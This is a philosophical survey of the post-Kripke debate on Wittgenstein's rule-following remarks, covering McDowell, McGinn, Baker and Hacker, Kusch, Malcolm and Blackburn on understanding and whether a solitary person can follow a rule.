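Zalabardo proposes another way to read §195, on which Wittgenstein distinguishes two senses in which someone can grasp a whole use at once. In the objectionable sense, she makes contact with the universal through a special mental process that takes place alongside the familiar ones. In the harmless sense, only familiar processes occur, such as a formula coming to mind or her thinking "That's easy!", and the circumstances entitle us to say that she has understood. Zalabardo acknowledges a problem with this reading. At §179 Wittgenstein denies that "Now I can go on" is short for a description of the circumstances, so her understanding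 can't simply consist in them. Zalabardo does not claim that the view he finds in Wittgenstein is stable.

Marie McGinn, who shares McDowell's dislike of Wright's account, makes a related criticism in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*. She draws on McDowell's later papers, where he commits himself further than in 1984. There he says that for a person with the right training, the signpost itself shows the way, not the signpost under an interpretation. He also describes understanding the principle of a series as a definite state, which begins complete at a certain moment and in the light of which it is "completely settled" what one should write at every later point. McGinn asks how this differs from the thought that the future use is present in a queer way.

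She tests McDowell's view on §§139 to 141. Suppose that when someone says "cube", a drawing of a cube comes before my mind. On McDowell's account, the bare drawing fits many uses, but for me, after my training, it requires one. If so, Wittgenstein should have said that a picture can force a particular application on a trained person. He says instead that the picture suggested a certain use to us, and that he could also have used it differently. Our belief that it forced one on us consisted in the fact that no other had occurred to us. And when he allows that a picture and an application can clash, he explains the clash by how people generally apply the picture.

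McGinn reads the end of the second paragraph of §201 similarly. Wittgenstein says there that the way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation shows itself in what we *call* obeying the rule and going against it. She takes this to direct us to the ordinary criteria by which we judge whether someone has followed a rule, and away from any power that the rule or a state of mind acquires through training. She therefore also reads the remark about the ground differently from McDowell, who thinks we dig too deep when we try to describe language in terms that leave out norms. She takes the ground to be our ordinary use of words such as "understand" and "mean", and thinks we already dig too deep when we look for a state that would make this use intelligible. In her view, it is enough to describe how we distinguish "25 × 25 = 625" from "Everyone who multiplies 25 by itself gets 625", and how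 we justify and test the two in different ways.

McDowell usually answers the charge of platonism by saying that his critics are still asking for a theory of what understanding consists in. This answer has little force against McGinn, who does not want such a theory either. She seems right that the cube passage fits her reading better than his, and that "a state that settles everything in advance" is hard to separate from the picture whose hold Wittgenstein was trying to loosen. But she agrees with McDowell that Kripke's paradox comes from a misunderstanding, and she does not object to a teacher who says "I already knew, when I gave the order, that he ought to write 1002 after 1000." McDowell thinks this sentence is true because of the state of understanding the teacher was in, which we can describe only in terms of meaning and rules. McGinn thinks we should look at when people say such things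 and what they do with them, and that we go wrong as soon as we picture a state that already contained the step to 1002.

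## Baker and Hacker's objection of 1984 and 1985, that a rule and its applications need no link between them

The Oxford philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker agree with McDowell that Kripke's paradox comes from a misunderstanding. But they deny that understanding "+2" is a state in which the step to 1002 is already settled. In their view, understanding the rule is closer to an ability, and nothing has to connect the rule with the step.

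Baker and Hacker were already writing a commentary on the *Philosophical Investigations* when Kripke published his lecture. They replied first in an article, "On misunderstanding Wittgenstein" (Baker and Hacker 1984), and then, the same year, in a short book of three essays, *Scepticism, Rules and Language*. The volume of their commentary that deals with rules, *Rules, Grammar and Necessity*, followed in 1985. Hacker revised it extensively for a second edition in 2009, after Baker's death.

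### The evidence from Wittgenstein's manuscripts

Baker and Hacker concluded from the published text and Wittgenstein's preparatory notebooks that Kripke's reading is very far from anything Wittgenstein intended. They gave the notebooks a lot of weight because Wittgenstein repeatedly redrafted his remarks on rules.

Baker and Hacker also argue from the history of the text. The second edition of their *Rules, Grammar and Necessity* (2009) describes a draft of 1937 and 1938 that ran roughly from §1 to §189 of the published *Investigations* and then turned to logic and mathematics. Wittgenstein dropped the mathematical continuation only in 1944, keeping eight pages that became §§189–197 and writing new material to follow them. According to *The Paradox in PU § 201*, §198 seems to date from 1944 and §201 from somewhat later. So for about seven years Wittgenstein had a version in which the example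 of the pupil who writes 1004 led to questions about proof and inference, without the paradox of §201. The paradox's late addition makes it harder to believe that he built the discussion around it, though it could still be important, since an author may find the best statement of a problem last.

One of Wittgenstein's notebooks contains an outline headed "Plan", probably from 1943 or 1944. In the first entry he asks how a rule can determine what he has to do, and in the second he says that following a rule presupposes agreement. Later he asks how agreement can be a condition of language, and what makes mathematics inexorable. He does not mention a doubt about whether anyone means anything. A defender of Kripke could point out that agreement comes directly after the question about rules, as it does in Kripke's own solution. Baker and Hacker instead think the order reflects Wittgenstein's aim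 of showing that language can depend on agreement without logic becoming any less strict.

Older remarks on orders and expectations also support Baker and Hacker. Hacker, in *I should have liked to produce a good book*, dates most of §§428–465 to 1929–1932. In these remarks Wittgenstein discusses the idea that an act of understanding has to close a gap between an order and its execution. Hacker's example is an order to shut the door. If the man disobeys, he fails to do the very thing he was ordered to do. We use the same words to give the order and to say what would comply with it, and we don't have to find out that the two match. If Baker and Hacker are right to treat accord with a rule in the same way, Wittgenstein had rejected the gap between a rule and its application long before he wrote §201.

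Some of the early material supports Kripke, though. *The Paradox in PU § 201* quotes a *Blue Book* passage in which someone has to square 1, 2, 3 and 4 and writes 1, 4, 9, 16. Wittgenstein comments that this fits the rule of squaring but also "any number of other rules", and fits none of them better than the others. This is very close to how Kripke begins his argument. At the time, Wittgenstein tried to single out one rule by saying that a rule is involved in a calculation when its formula is part of the calculation. He abandoned this idea a year later in the *Brown Book*, remarking that if a parrot had uttered the right formula, we would not say that it could continue the series.

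The same essay warns against hunting for passages in the notebooks, because an isolated remark shows only what Wittgenstein once wrote, not what he concluded. The warning applies to both sides. The manuscripts do establish that Wittgenstein had known for a decade that any stretch of behaviour fits many rules, and that he planned a book in which this did not lead to scepticism about meaning.

### Whether the sceptic can ask his question

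Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about what you mean, rather than merely doubting that we can know it. Baker and Hacker object that this position is no longer scepticism and is self-refuting. Karczmarczyk (2007) explains in *Estudio crítico, Martin Kusch* that the truth of a sentence depends partly on its meaning, so if the sceptic were right, the sentence stating his conclusion could not be true.

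Kripke designed his sceptical solution to avoid this result. The objection is more damaging when applied to the sceptic's opening question. To raise his doubt, the sceptic works out from the definition of quaddition, in the ordinary way, that it gives 5 for 68 and 57. He does not ask what fact makes 5, and not 7, the answer the definition requires. If he did, he could not say how quaddition differs from addition, and would have no rival hypothesis to put to you. So he demands that you justify the ordinary connection between a rule and its application when you explain "plus", although he relies on that connection himself to explain "quus".

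Kripke foresaw part of this. He lets both speakers use their words with their present meanings at the start, and withdraws that permission once the argument is complete. This can be legitimate, as in the usual proof that no fraction equals the square root of 2, which begins by supposing that some fraction does. But a reader who finishes that proof still understands the word "fraction", whereas a reader who accepted that no word means anything could no longer say what the premises were. An argument like the sceptic's can therefore show that one of its assumptions is false, but nobody can coherently accept its conclusion. On Baker and Hacker's reading, Wittgenstein uses the paradox this way in §201, to discredit the assumption that every application of a rule needs an interpretation.

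### The internal relation between "+2" and 1002

Baker and Hacker hold that a rule is internally related to the acts that accord with it. A relation between two things is internal if they could not be what they are without it. Navy blue is darker than sky blue, and this relation is internal because a colour that was not darker than sky blue would not be navy. A cup's position to the left of a plate is an external relation, because the cup would still be the same cup if someone moved it.

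Cunningham (2008), in *The Continuity of Wittgenstein's Critical Meta-Philosophy*, illustrates the idea with castling in chess, which is allowed only when no piece stands between the king and the rook. If players could castle across a bishop, they would be playing by a different rule. Likewise, a rule that leads from 1000 to 1004 is a different rule from "+2", not "+2" with a surprising application.

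An assistant might claim to know exactly which rule the teacher meant by "+2", but say he has yet to find out whether 1002 or 1004 comes after 1000. The teacher's rule and the pupil's differ only in steps of this kind, so he cannot tell them apart. He knows a sign and some examples, but does not yet know which rule is meant. Once he does know, he has nothing left to discover about whether 1002 accords with it, so there is no point at which he has the rule but still needs something else to connect it to 1002.

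People can know a rule without knowing all its results. Someone may know how to calculate the digits of π and have no idea what the thousandth digit is. A tired child who writes 1003 after 1000, then crosses it out when she looks again, still knows which rule she was following. The claim should therefore be that knowing which rule is meant requires knowing what counts as applying it correctly. For "+2", the step from 1000 to 1002 is as simple as any step a teacher would use to explain the rule, so anyone sincerely unsure about it has not understood the explanation.

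Hacker lists seven misguided attempts to explain why the pupil should have written 1002. One is that the teacher meant him to. This is true, but it fails as an explanation if we picture her meaning it as a mental act that anticipated every step. Another is that each step requires an intuition. Hacker replies that if you needed an intuition to continue the natural numbers, you would also need one to continue 0, 0, 0, 0. A third is that the pupil had to interpret the order. But an interpretation, in Wittgenstein's narrow sense, is another expression of the rule, and if the first expression needed something more to determine 1002, so would the second.

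When Hacker adapts the list to the word "red", he adds another mistaken answer, that calling a thing red is correct because everyone else calls it red. His objection also applies to numbers. If the whole class, including the teacher, wrote 1004 after 1000, they would agree with one another, but 1004 would still not be two more than 1000. Either they would all have made a mistake or they would have begun to use "+2" for a different rule.

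Agreement still matters to Baker and Hacker, but as a background condition. People respond to training in similar ways, and mathematicians rarely quarrel over whether something is a proof. Without such regularities, calculating and proving would lose their point, but the regularities are not part of what we mean by "proof". Similarly, nobody could play tennis if the balls floated away, but the umpire does not consult the law of gravity to decide whether a ball was in. Lugg (1988), reviewing the first edition, thought that few readers who kept this account in mind would still regard Wittgenstein as a relativist.

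One sentence in the 2009 edition may seem to let the link back in. Hacker writes there that "internal relations are the fruits of a normative practice". If a practice produces the relation between "+2" and 1002, it looks as though the practice connects them after all. The comparison with chess helps here too. People had to invent chess, and there would be no bishops if nobody had ever played it. But nobody has to do anything more to connect the bishop with its diagonals, because a piece that moved otherwise would not be a bishop. Similarly, there is a rule "+2" only because people use such formulas as standards, appealing to them and correcting one another by them. (Norman Malcolm, in *Wittgenstein on language and rules*, insisted against Hacker that these people must form a community.)

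Hacker came to think the number series was a poor example for ordinary words, because Wittgenstein had designed it for the philosophy of mathematics. He suggests using a colour word instead. When a shopkeeper points to a sample and says "That colour is magenta", she is giving a rule for using the word, which she can later cite to show that some silk is not magenta. Suppose a customer calls magenta things magenta today and navy-blue things magenta tomorrow, and insists that he is using the word exactly as before.

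In notes from 1936 Wittgenstein imagined a people who do something similar. They have seven colour words and every day change what each one applies to, so that on Tuesday they use "blue" for the things they called "red" on Monday. They can reasonably say that each word always means the same, as we say of "tomorrow", although it refers to a different date each day. Whether someone is going on in the same way therefore depends on the rule in question, and the customer who is wrong in the shop would be right among these people.

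The argument so far concerns only rules. Even if addition is internally related to 125, the sceptic can still ask what makes it true that you meant addition. Crispin Wright later objected that appealing to the internal relation only moves the problem to this question. Baker and Hacker's response depends on their account of understanding a rule.

### Understanding as an ability, and how we recognise it

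In §§143–155 Wittgenstein describes how a pupil learns to write down series of numbers. The teacher may guide the pupil's hand at first, but eventually the pupil has to go on by himself. If he writes the numerals in random order, the lesson breaks down. If he copies 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we may be tempted to say that he has understood wrongly. Wittgenstein sees no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes. He also cannot say how far the pupil has to continue correctly before the pupil has mastered the system.

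A speaker in §146 gives the natural reply that understanding must be the state from which the correct numbers come, not the writing of them. Wittgenstein asks when the pupil is in this state. Does he know how to apply the rule day and night, or only while he is thinking about it? A person can be in pain continuously for two hours, but it makes little sense to say that she understood the word "plus" continuously for two hours. Wittgenstein compares understanding with the ability to play chess. It would be silly to ask whether someone can play chess only while making a move, and whether she can play the whole of chess during each move. In §150 he says that the grammar of "know" is closely related to that of "can", "is able to" and "understand".

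Baker and Hacker take this comparison as the key to the passage. Understanding "+2" is akin to being able to continue a series correctly and to use the rule as a standard. It is not an event, although it may begin suddenly. At §151 one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and another, watching, exclaims that he can go on. The watcher may have just thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may simply write 41. No single experience is common to all these cases, and someone who was unable to continue could have any of these experiences. According to §§154 and 155, the circumstances justify him in saying that he can go on, for example that he has learnt algebra and used formulas like this before.

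The comparison with abilities makes the state that Kripke called mysterious seem much less mysterious. He wondered how a finite mind could be in a state that bears on endlessly many sums. Hacker answers that "Abilities cannot be said to contain their exercise." Someone who can greet strangers politely doesn't carry a list of every stranger she might meet, and her ability need not stop at any particular number of them. Kripke also wondered how you could know what you mean without finding a special experience inside yourself. But a woman who learnt to swim as a child doesn't need to look inward to say that she can swim.

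We ordinarily say that someone understands a rule on three grounds: she applies it correctly in new cases, she can explain it when asked (for instance by saying "you leave out every other number" or by giving examples), and she uses it to correct her own and other people's mistakes. These are *criteria* for understanding, meaning that someone who did not know they count in favour of it would not know what "understand" means.

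We do not infer a hidden understanding from what people write, explain and correct. A doctor can treat a rash as a sign of infection because an independent test has shown that the two go together. We have no such independent test for understanding. Suppose a neurologist found a structure in the brain of everyone who understands "+2". She would first have had to separate the people who understand from those who don't, and she could have done that only by what they write, explain and correct. If she later found the structure in the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 and defends it, we would doubt her theory before we concluded that he understood.

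We can also be wrong about whether a child understands. She may have learnt the even numbers up to 1010 by heart, or be copying from a neighbour. When we suspect this, we ask her to start from another number or to tell us why 1003 is wrong. Her answers are further grounds of the same ordinary kind, so the possibility of error does not show that understanding is something separate that lies behind them all.

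The sceptic will ask whether the ability is the ability to add or the ability to quadd. Baker and Hacker cannot answer by describing the ability without mentioning the rule, since we say which ability a person has by saying what would count as exercising it correctly. So they do not provide a constitutive fact, and they do not think a woman who means addition needs one. She was taught addition and explains it properly, and nothing she does suggests anything else. Their case depends on the principle that a doubt needs a reason. Kripke would say he has a reason, since everything she has done and said is compatible with quaddition under some interpretation of her words. They would reply that this is a reason only for someone who assumes she has to interpret her words before they can mean anything.

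### Kusch's defence of Kripke

Baker and Hacker's attack persuaded most specialists. Kusch (2006), in *Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein*, quotes the Wittgenstein scholars Cora Diamond and Meredith Williams as calling it "entirely convincing". Jane Heal was among the few who objected, and found Baker and Hacker's book, *Scepticism, Rules and Language*, "unpleasant and unrewarding". Kusch argues that Kripke's interpretation is "by and large, on target". Karczmarczyk counts eleven charges that Kusch takes from the book, and reports that Kusch rejects all but one.

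Kusch begins his defence by asking for whom the paradox is a paradox. He thinks that Kripke's sceptic attacks meaning determinism, his name for a set of seven assumptions that philosophers tend to hold together. On this view, a person means addition by "+" because of a mental state that belongs to her alone. She knows it directly and can justify her answers by it, and it already contains every later application of the sign. The view also includes the classical realism that Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up. The sceptic shows, without adding any standards of his own, that the determinist's assumptions cannot all be true.

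This gives Kusch an answer to the objection that Wittgenstein was no sceptic. One can oppose a sceptic by producing the fact he asks for, or by showing that his challenge depends on assumptions nobody should accept. Most people who read Wittgenstein as an opponent of scepticism mean the second kind of opposition, which Kusch also finds in Kripke's sceptical solution. If Kusch is right, the dispute over whether to call Wittgenstein a sceptic is largely verbal.

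The charge of self-refutation also loses its force, because an argument against a picture of meaning does not conclude by denying that people mean things. Kusch's Kripke can even say that it is a fact that Jones means addition, provided that "fact" implies no theory about what makes sentences true. He can therefore use "plus" and "quus" with their ordinary meanings throughout.

Baker and Hacker also object that Kripke uses communal agreement in place of an internal relation. Kusch can point out that the sceptical solution does not define the correct answer as the one most people give. He stresses that its conditions for saying that Jones means addition are only often necessary and frequently sufficient. Jones is not automatically wrong when he differs from the others. On this account, a defender of Kripke can agree that 125 is simply what addition requires, and deny only that Jones's grasp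 of this explains why he answers as he does.

The one charge that Kusch accepts concerns Wittgenstein's discussion of private language, which begins at §243. Kripke took this discussion to apply a conclusion about rules, already reached by §202, to the special case of sensations. Baker and Hacker argued that it is about a separate question, whether someone could give a word its meaning by using a private experience as a sample. Kusch concedes this, and agrees that Wittgenstein shows there that a private linguist could not set up rules for using words.

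Kusch holds that none of the objections to Kripke is decisive. He seems right about self-refutation, and right that Kripke never made majority opinion the standard for a correct sum. But Baker and Hacker read Wittgenstein's text better on the most important point. According to Karczmarczyk, Kusch's sceptic grants the determinist that any facts constituting meaning would have to be as the determinist imagines them. When that picture fails, he concludes that there are no such facts and has to look for something to replace them. Wittgenstein rejects the determinist's picture without granting that meaning would have to fit it. At §195, as McDowell pointed out, he objects only to the thought that a word's future use is present "in a queer way".

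### How they differ from McDowell, and whether they are quietists

Baker and Hacker disagree with McDowell about the role of custom. McDowell needs it to explain how a reaction nobody has justified can still be correct. Baker and Hacker hold that there can be no rules without a practice, but that the practice plays no further role when the pupil comes to 1000. They also deny McDowell's claim, in his later papers, that understanding is a state in the light of which every later step is settled, so Marie McGinn's complaint against him does not apply to them.

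Baker and Hacker's view can seem too obvious to help anyone. Cunningham puts them in what he calls the "banal" wing of Wittgenstein's interpreters, and thinks McDowell comes closer to making the remarks on rules both interesting and coherent. He observes that nobody would seriously deny that a rule is internally related to what it requires. That is true, but people do deny what follows from it. Someone who asks what carries the pupil from "+2" to 1002 has usually accepted the truism but still looks for a mechanism. Cunningham reads the sections up to §197 as showing that there is no place for such a mechanism.

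Whether Baker and Hacker count as quietists depends on whether they rely on a general account of language, not on how much they write. The 2009 edition devotes some 370 pages to the remarks from §185 to §242, about 130 of them to a single essay on grammar and necessity, but removing a confusion can take a great deal of description. Giesewetter (2011), in *Resolute Readings of Later Wittgenstein and the Challenge of Avoiding Hierarchies*, reports Oskari Kuusela's objection that they do rely on such an account. Baker and Hacker hold that speaking a language really is an activity governed by rules, whereas on Kuusela's reading Wittgenstein only compares it with one where the comparison helps. Kuusela also finds a regress in their position. They try to establish that language is governed by rules by examining the grammar of the word "rule", but on their own view, examining a word's grammar already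 means setting out rules for it. Lugg, who admired the first edition, also allowed that it might underrate the therapeutic side of Wittgenstein's thought.

The label fits their treatment of Kripke's question, because they offer no fact that constitutes meaning addition and argue that nobody needs one. It does not fit their philosophy of language as a whole, which contains general claims that Kuusela has good reason to dispute. Their argument about the pupil does not need those claims, because everyone can accept that "+2" is a rule, whether or not every word has rules as a number series does. Extending the argument to "magenta" is less secure, since it requires us to agree that the shopkeeper who points to her sample is laying down a rule.

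## Whether a solitary person can follow a rule, 1984 to 1990

McDowell, Baker and Hacker all deny that Wittgenstein left a sceptical problem to solve, but they disagree about what it takes to follow a rule. Their disagreement centres on §202. Wittgenstein says in §201 that one can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and in §202 he infers that obeying a rule is a practice. He adds that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule". He concludes that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because otherwise thinking one was obeying it would be the same as obeying it.

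The word "practice" has two ordinary uses. A woman who does breathing exercises every morning has a practice, even if she worked them out herself and never told anyone. Giving presents at weddings is also a practice, but one that nobody could have alone. Wittgenstein may therefore require only a regular activity that other people could learn, or he may require a community that actually shares it.

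"Privately" is just as unclear. It could mean "alone" or "in a way that nobody else could ever understand". Wittgenstein uses the second sense at §243, where he introduces a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, a diary in a secret code is not private in this sense, since someone else could in principle decipher it. If §202 excludes only what nobody else could understand, it does not rule out a person following a rule alone.

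### A Crusoe who has never met anyone

Hacker (2010), in *Robinson Crusoe Sails Again*, traces the standard test case to a debate between Rush Rhees and A. J. Ayer just after the *Philosophical Investigations* came out. They asked whether someone who had been alone on a desert island since infancy could invent a language. Ayer thought such a person could surely make up words for the plants and animals around him, and saw no reason why he could not name his sensations too. Rhees denied that such a person could follow a rule or use any language.

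The dispute is about whether a person who has never met anyone else could follow a rule. Daniel Defoe's Crusoe can't settle it, because he learned English and arithmetic while growing up in England, and everyone agrees that he can go on using them alone.

Suppose this lifelong Crusoe keeps a calendar. Each morning he cuts one notch in a tree, and each row has six short notches followed by a long one. He hangs up fish to dry when he begins a row and eats it on the day of the long notch. Once, during a fever, he cuts the long notch after only three short ones. The fish is still wet. He compares the row with the rows above, scrapes out the long notch and cuts a short one in its place.

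A solitary person who changes a mark he has made seems to have corrected a mistake. If so, he was following a rule, and what he thought it required differed from what it did require. But we could also say that he makes marks in a regular way, sometimes makes them differently, and sometimes changes them afterwards. A thrush that repeats a phrase is regular too, and we don't say it is following a rule.

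### Malcolm's case for a community

Norman Malcolm, a former student and friend of Wittgenstein's, thought that a person who had always been alone could not follow a rule. In *Wittgenstein on language and rules* he argues that if drivers constantly disagreed about which way signposts pointed, the boards would no longer be signposts. He takes from Wittgenstein the idea that the agreement needed lies in what people do, not in what they believe, and that it normally stays in the background. A driver who comes to a signpost does not stop other motorists to ask their opinions, and Malcolm does not claim that the majority decides what is correct.

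Malcolm quotes a lecture in which Wittgenstein imagines people multiplying numbers with a thousand digits. Beyond a certain point their results differ, and checking doesn't help. Asked which result would be right, Wittgenstein answers, "This has ceased to be a calculation". Elsewhere Wittgenstein writes that if people could not agree in applying rules, there would be a confusion of tongues and no language. Baker and Hacker had said that without agreement there would be no *common* concept of addition. Malcolm objects that Wittgenstein never adds such a qualification, and says that language itself would come to an end.

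These passages are not enough to support Malcolm's position, because they all concern groups whose members try to do the same thing and fail to agree, while the calendar-keeper has nobody to disagree with. Two people who cannot agree on the rules of chess cannot play it together, but it doesn't follow that neither of them can play patience.

The other passages Malcolm cites, most of them from *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, are closer to the case of a solitary person. In one, a chimpanzee scratches a figure in the earth and a second chimpanzee scratches a row of such figures. Wittgenstein says that the first has not given a rule and the second is not following one, whatever went on in their minds. He would speak of a rule if we saw something like instruction, including imitation, failed attempts, reward and punishment, and if the trained animal then went on correctly with figures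 it had never seen. Malcolm points out that a person who has always been alone has had no such training. In another passage, a caveman amuses himself by drawing a regular pattern on the wall. Wittgenstein denies that he acts on a rule just because *we* can write down a formula for what he draws.

Both examples show that following a rule takes more than regularity, but not that it takes a second person. The caveman only draws, whereas the calendar-keeper goes back over his rows and changes what doesn't fit. In the caveman passage, Wittgenstein also says that a rule I give myself is a rule only because it is analogous to what people call a rule in their dealings with one another. A solitary activity could be analogous to a social one in the ways that matter.

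Wittgenstein once asks directly whether a solitary person could calculate or follow a rule, and then whether these questions are perhaps like asking whether a solitary person can carry on a trade, which nobody can do alone. Malcolm thinks Wittgenstein took the questions to be alike, while Baker and Hacker think he took them to be different. Wittgenstein did not answer, so we cannot tell from the passage which reading is right.

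Malcolm also argues, without relying on quotations, that a sign has a correct use only if that use is independent of what any particular speaker does with it. The English word "blue" meets this condition, since it means what it does however I use it. The islander's notches have only the use he gives them, so in Malcolm's view it makes no sense to say that he has used them wrongly. Malcolm admits that people naturally think otherwise. He quotes Colin McGinn, who thought God could make a universe whose only inhabitant, ever, was someone who followed rules.

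The argument seems to confuse two kinds of independence. The islander's rule depends on his whole way of using the notches, but it is independent of any single notch, and a mistake requires only that second kind of independence. If a rule had to be independent of everything its users ever do with it, the rule for "blue" would fail too, because English speakers as a group have no outsider to correct them.

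### Baker and Hacker's reply

Baker and Hacker read §§199 and 202 as emphasizing repeated occasions, not the number of people. They hold that a practice must be shareable but need not actually be shared. Its user must be able to teach it, and a learner must be able to come to judge whether a given act applies it correctly. "The rule and nothing but the rule determines what is correct", they wrote in 1985, relying on their view that a rule is internally related to the acts that accord with it. On this view, whether 1002 is the right number to write after 1000 when following "+2" does not depend on other people's agreement or presence.

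Malcolm found this seriously misleading, because the words of a rule are lifeless without people who agree in applying them. He also objected to Baker and Hacker's remark that when a rule is given, its extension, the series of results it yields, is given too. Wittgenstein says in a notebook that a rule is *not* an extension, and that to follow a rule is to form an extension. People have to write out the series, and they could get different results.

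That last point is true, but Baker and Hacker do not deny it. They are saying which results are correct, whereas Malcolm is asking what has to be in place before anyone has a rule. He accepts that a person who does not write 1002 after 1000 is not following "+2", but he disagrees with them about whether a rule needs several users before it can require anything.

In *Malcolm on Language and Rules*, Baker and Hacker (1990) reply that they never denied some connection between following a rule and agreement. They accept that a *shared* language requires agreement, both in definitions and in judgements. But they think the concept of a language is tied loosely enough to that of a community that we could apply it to someone whose signs nobody else uses. Malcolm had complained that they made Wittgenstein less original, since it is not very striking to say that people need agreement in order to share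 a language. They replied that this thought is less striking but "has the merit of being a true thought".

The two sides also argued over §243, where Wittgenstein says that we could imagine people who spoke only in monologue, and an explorer who succeeded in translating their speech. Malcolm supposes that these people had an ordinary upbringing and then joined a silent monastic order, or lost all interest in one another after some affliction. The published text allows this, but Baker and Hacker relied on an earlier draft. They reported that Wittgenstein wrote there that there could be people who *know* only the language-games (uses of words together with the activities they belong to) that one plays by oneself, such as giving oneself orders. Monks who had once talked to their parents would not fit this description, because they would know other language-games as well.

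In another notebook remark, Wittgenstein describes someone who lives alone and draws the things around him on the wall of his cave. Wittgenstein calls the drawings a picture-language that others could readily understand. Malcolm compares them with a small child's drawing of a house, which is recognisable but follows no rules. He may be right about drawings, but the manuscripts support Baker and Hacker on the narrower question of whether Wittgenstein meant to exclude a solitary speaker. Hacker later wrote that following rules is a social practice for human beings, but that Wittgenstein's notes also allowed for a solitary practice.

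### Blackburn's argument from individual practice

Blackburn reached a similar conclusion about Crusoe by different reasoning. In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) argues that a community can give Kripke's sceptic no answer that an individual could not also give. He is not a quietist. He thinks that when we say someone follows a rule, we express an attitude towards that person, though he sees nothing wrong with calling what we say a fact.

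Everyone's sums taken together are finite in number, just as one person's are, and some numbers are too large for anybody to add. The members of a community might even have understood their lessons in different deviant ways, and agree so far only because no case has come up on which they would differ. Blackburn calls such a community "thoroughly Goodmanned", after Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue". If an individual must point to a fact that excludes quaddition, the community must point to a fact that shows it is not Goodmanned, and it is no better able to do so.

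On Kripke's sceptical solution, the members of a community need no fact about what each of them means. They treat one another as meaning addition when their answers match well enough. Blackburn replies that an individual can treat his past self in the same way, since the successive stages of one person's life are like the members of a community. For example, someone keeping a calendar alone finds that today's row matches last month's, and treats himself as still following the rule he followed then. It is hard to see why this match is not good enough if a match between neighbours is.

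If correctness were a matter of harmony, a community would have an advantage over a solitary person. In an orchestra with no score and no standard for judging a single melody on its own, a player could still be wrong by clashing with the others. In arithmetic, though, I would still be right to say that 57 and 68 make 125 even if everyone else began to say 5.

Kripke allowed that we may say an islander follows rules, but held that in saying so we take him into our community and apply our criteria to him, and that we cannot say it of him "considered in isolation". Blackburn answers with an example of Michael Dummett's. A man alone on an island from birth finds a Rubik's cube and learns to solve it whenever he wants, perhaps using diagrams without which he fails. We use our own criteria when we judge that he follows a method, but we also use them when we judge that there is a tree on the island,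 and the tree would be there whatever we thought. This answer is convincing because Kripke's remark concerns what we do in making the judgement, not what has to be true of the man.

Blackburn accepts that rules depend on practice, and describes a practice as something in which success matters, which is why the fish is important in the story of the calendar. Someone who relies on his marks soon finds that he can be wrong, which he would have no reason to suspect if he made them and forgot them. But the long notch would have been just as wrong in a dry week when the fish was ready early, so the wet fish isn't what makes it wrong. The fish only gives him a reason to check the row, and he checks it against the rule.

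Blackburn goes further than Baker and Hacker. He imagines a man who classifies sensations that only he could know and uses the classification to predict which will return. This man's project can also go badly, and Blackburn finds nothing in §202 to rule it out. Any argument against it would have to come from the later remarks, starting at about §240. On Baker and Hacker's view, the man has no rule, because nobody else could learn it.

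### McDowell's reason for requiring a community

McDowell, who shares Blackburn's complaint about the crowd of wooden people, concludes that a community must be more than a collection of individuals with matching habits. Its members can hear what others mean without interpreting their words. He says meaning is possible only because people can know one another's meaning in this way, and one person's practice could not provide that.

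Blackburn had asked McDowell why an individual's practice would not do just as well. McDowell first warns that anyone attracted to the idea should make sure he is not really picturing a private interpretation, as when a man concentrates on a sensation, names it "S", and supposes he has now fixed how to use "S" for ever. Wittgenstein recommends imagining that the sensation keeps changing while the man's memory keeps deceiving him. The man would notice no difference, so whatever he thought he had fixed does nothing to guide him.

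The warning is right about the man with the sensation, but it does not apply to notches, which stay on the tree where a visitor could count them. McDowell himself says that one way to resist his argument for a community would be to show that we can stop treating understanding as interpretation without bringing in other people. The calendar-keeper looks like an example, because when he glances at a row of four notches, he sees that the fish needs three more days without working out what the notches stand for. McDowell could object that only a member of a community can have a thought like that, but this is what he has to prove.

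Suppose a sailor now lands on the island. After some weeks of watching, she can tell when the long notch is due, and one morning she points out that the islander has forgotten it. On Blackburn's view, the islander was already following a rule, because he had a technique that could go well or badly and he cared which. Baker and Hacker would agree, but only because his conduct was regular enough for her to learn the rule and correct him by it. For Malcolm, the notches become a calendar when the two of them teach, correct and agree with each other in using it. McDowell would also require that each can understand what the other means without working it out.

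Baker and Hacker's requirement is the best supported of these. Malcolm shows how much our own rules depend on agreement, but not that every possible rule must originate in it. The difference between the two views matters less when someone has to follow a rule that another person has given him. Baker and Hacker also hold that people who share a rule must agree in applying it, so a pupil following his teacher's "+2" must go on to 1002 as she does, whether or not the islander can follow a rule alone.

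## What the giver of an order meant about cases never considered, 1984 to 1998

A pupil who follows his teacher's order "+2" has to continue the series as she meant him to, so it matters what she meant about steps she never considered. Everyone who gives an order leaves some cases unconsidered, because nobody can think of everything another person might do in response.

Suppose a manager at a software company tells a programmer, "Make the failing tests pass." The tests are short programs that run parts of the company's product and check the results, and several have begun to report errors. The manager expects him to find the faults in the product and repair them. He deletes the tests instead, and the next report shows no failures. When she finds out, she says, "I didn't mean that." Yet deletion had not occurred to her when she gave the order, so she hadn't decided against it either. (Strictly,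 a test that no longer exists has not passed. But the programmer could have got round this by rewriting each test so that it checks nothing, and she would have objected just as much.)

### What the teacher already knew

In §187 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, the teacher insists that when she gave the order, she already knew the pupil ought to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein answers "Certainly", and adds that she can also say she meant it then. He warns her only against being misled by the grammar of "know" and "mean", which seem to describe something she did at that moment, as "said" or "thought" would. She doesn't want to claim that she thought of the step from 1000 to 1002. Even if she did, she did not also think of the steps from 1866 to 1868 and from 100034 to 100036. If she could mean only the steps she thought of, her order would have covered a handful of numbers at most.

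Wittgenstein suggests that her remark means roughly that if someone had asked her then what to write after 1000, she would have replied "1002". He doesn't doubt that this is true. He compares it with a man's remark that if somebody had fallen into the water just then, he would have jumped in after him. The man is not claiming that he was thinking about a rescue at the time.

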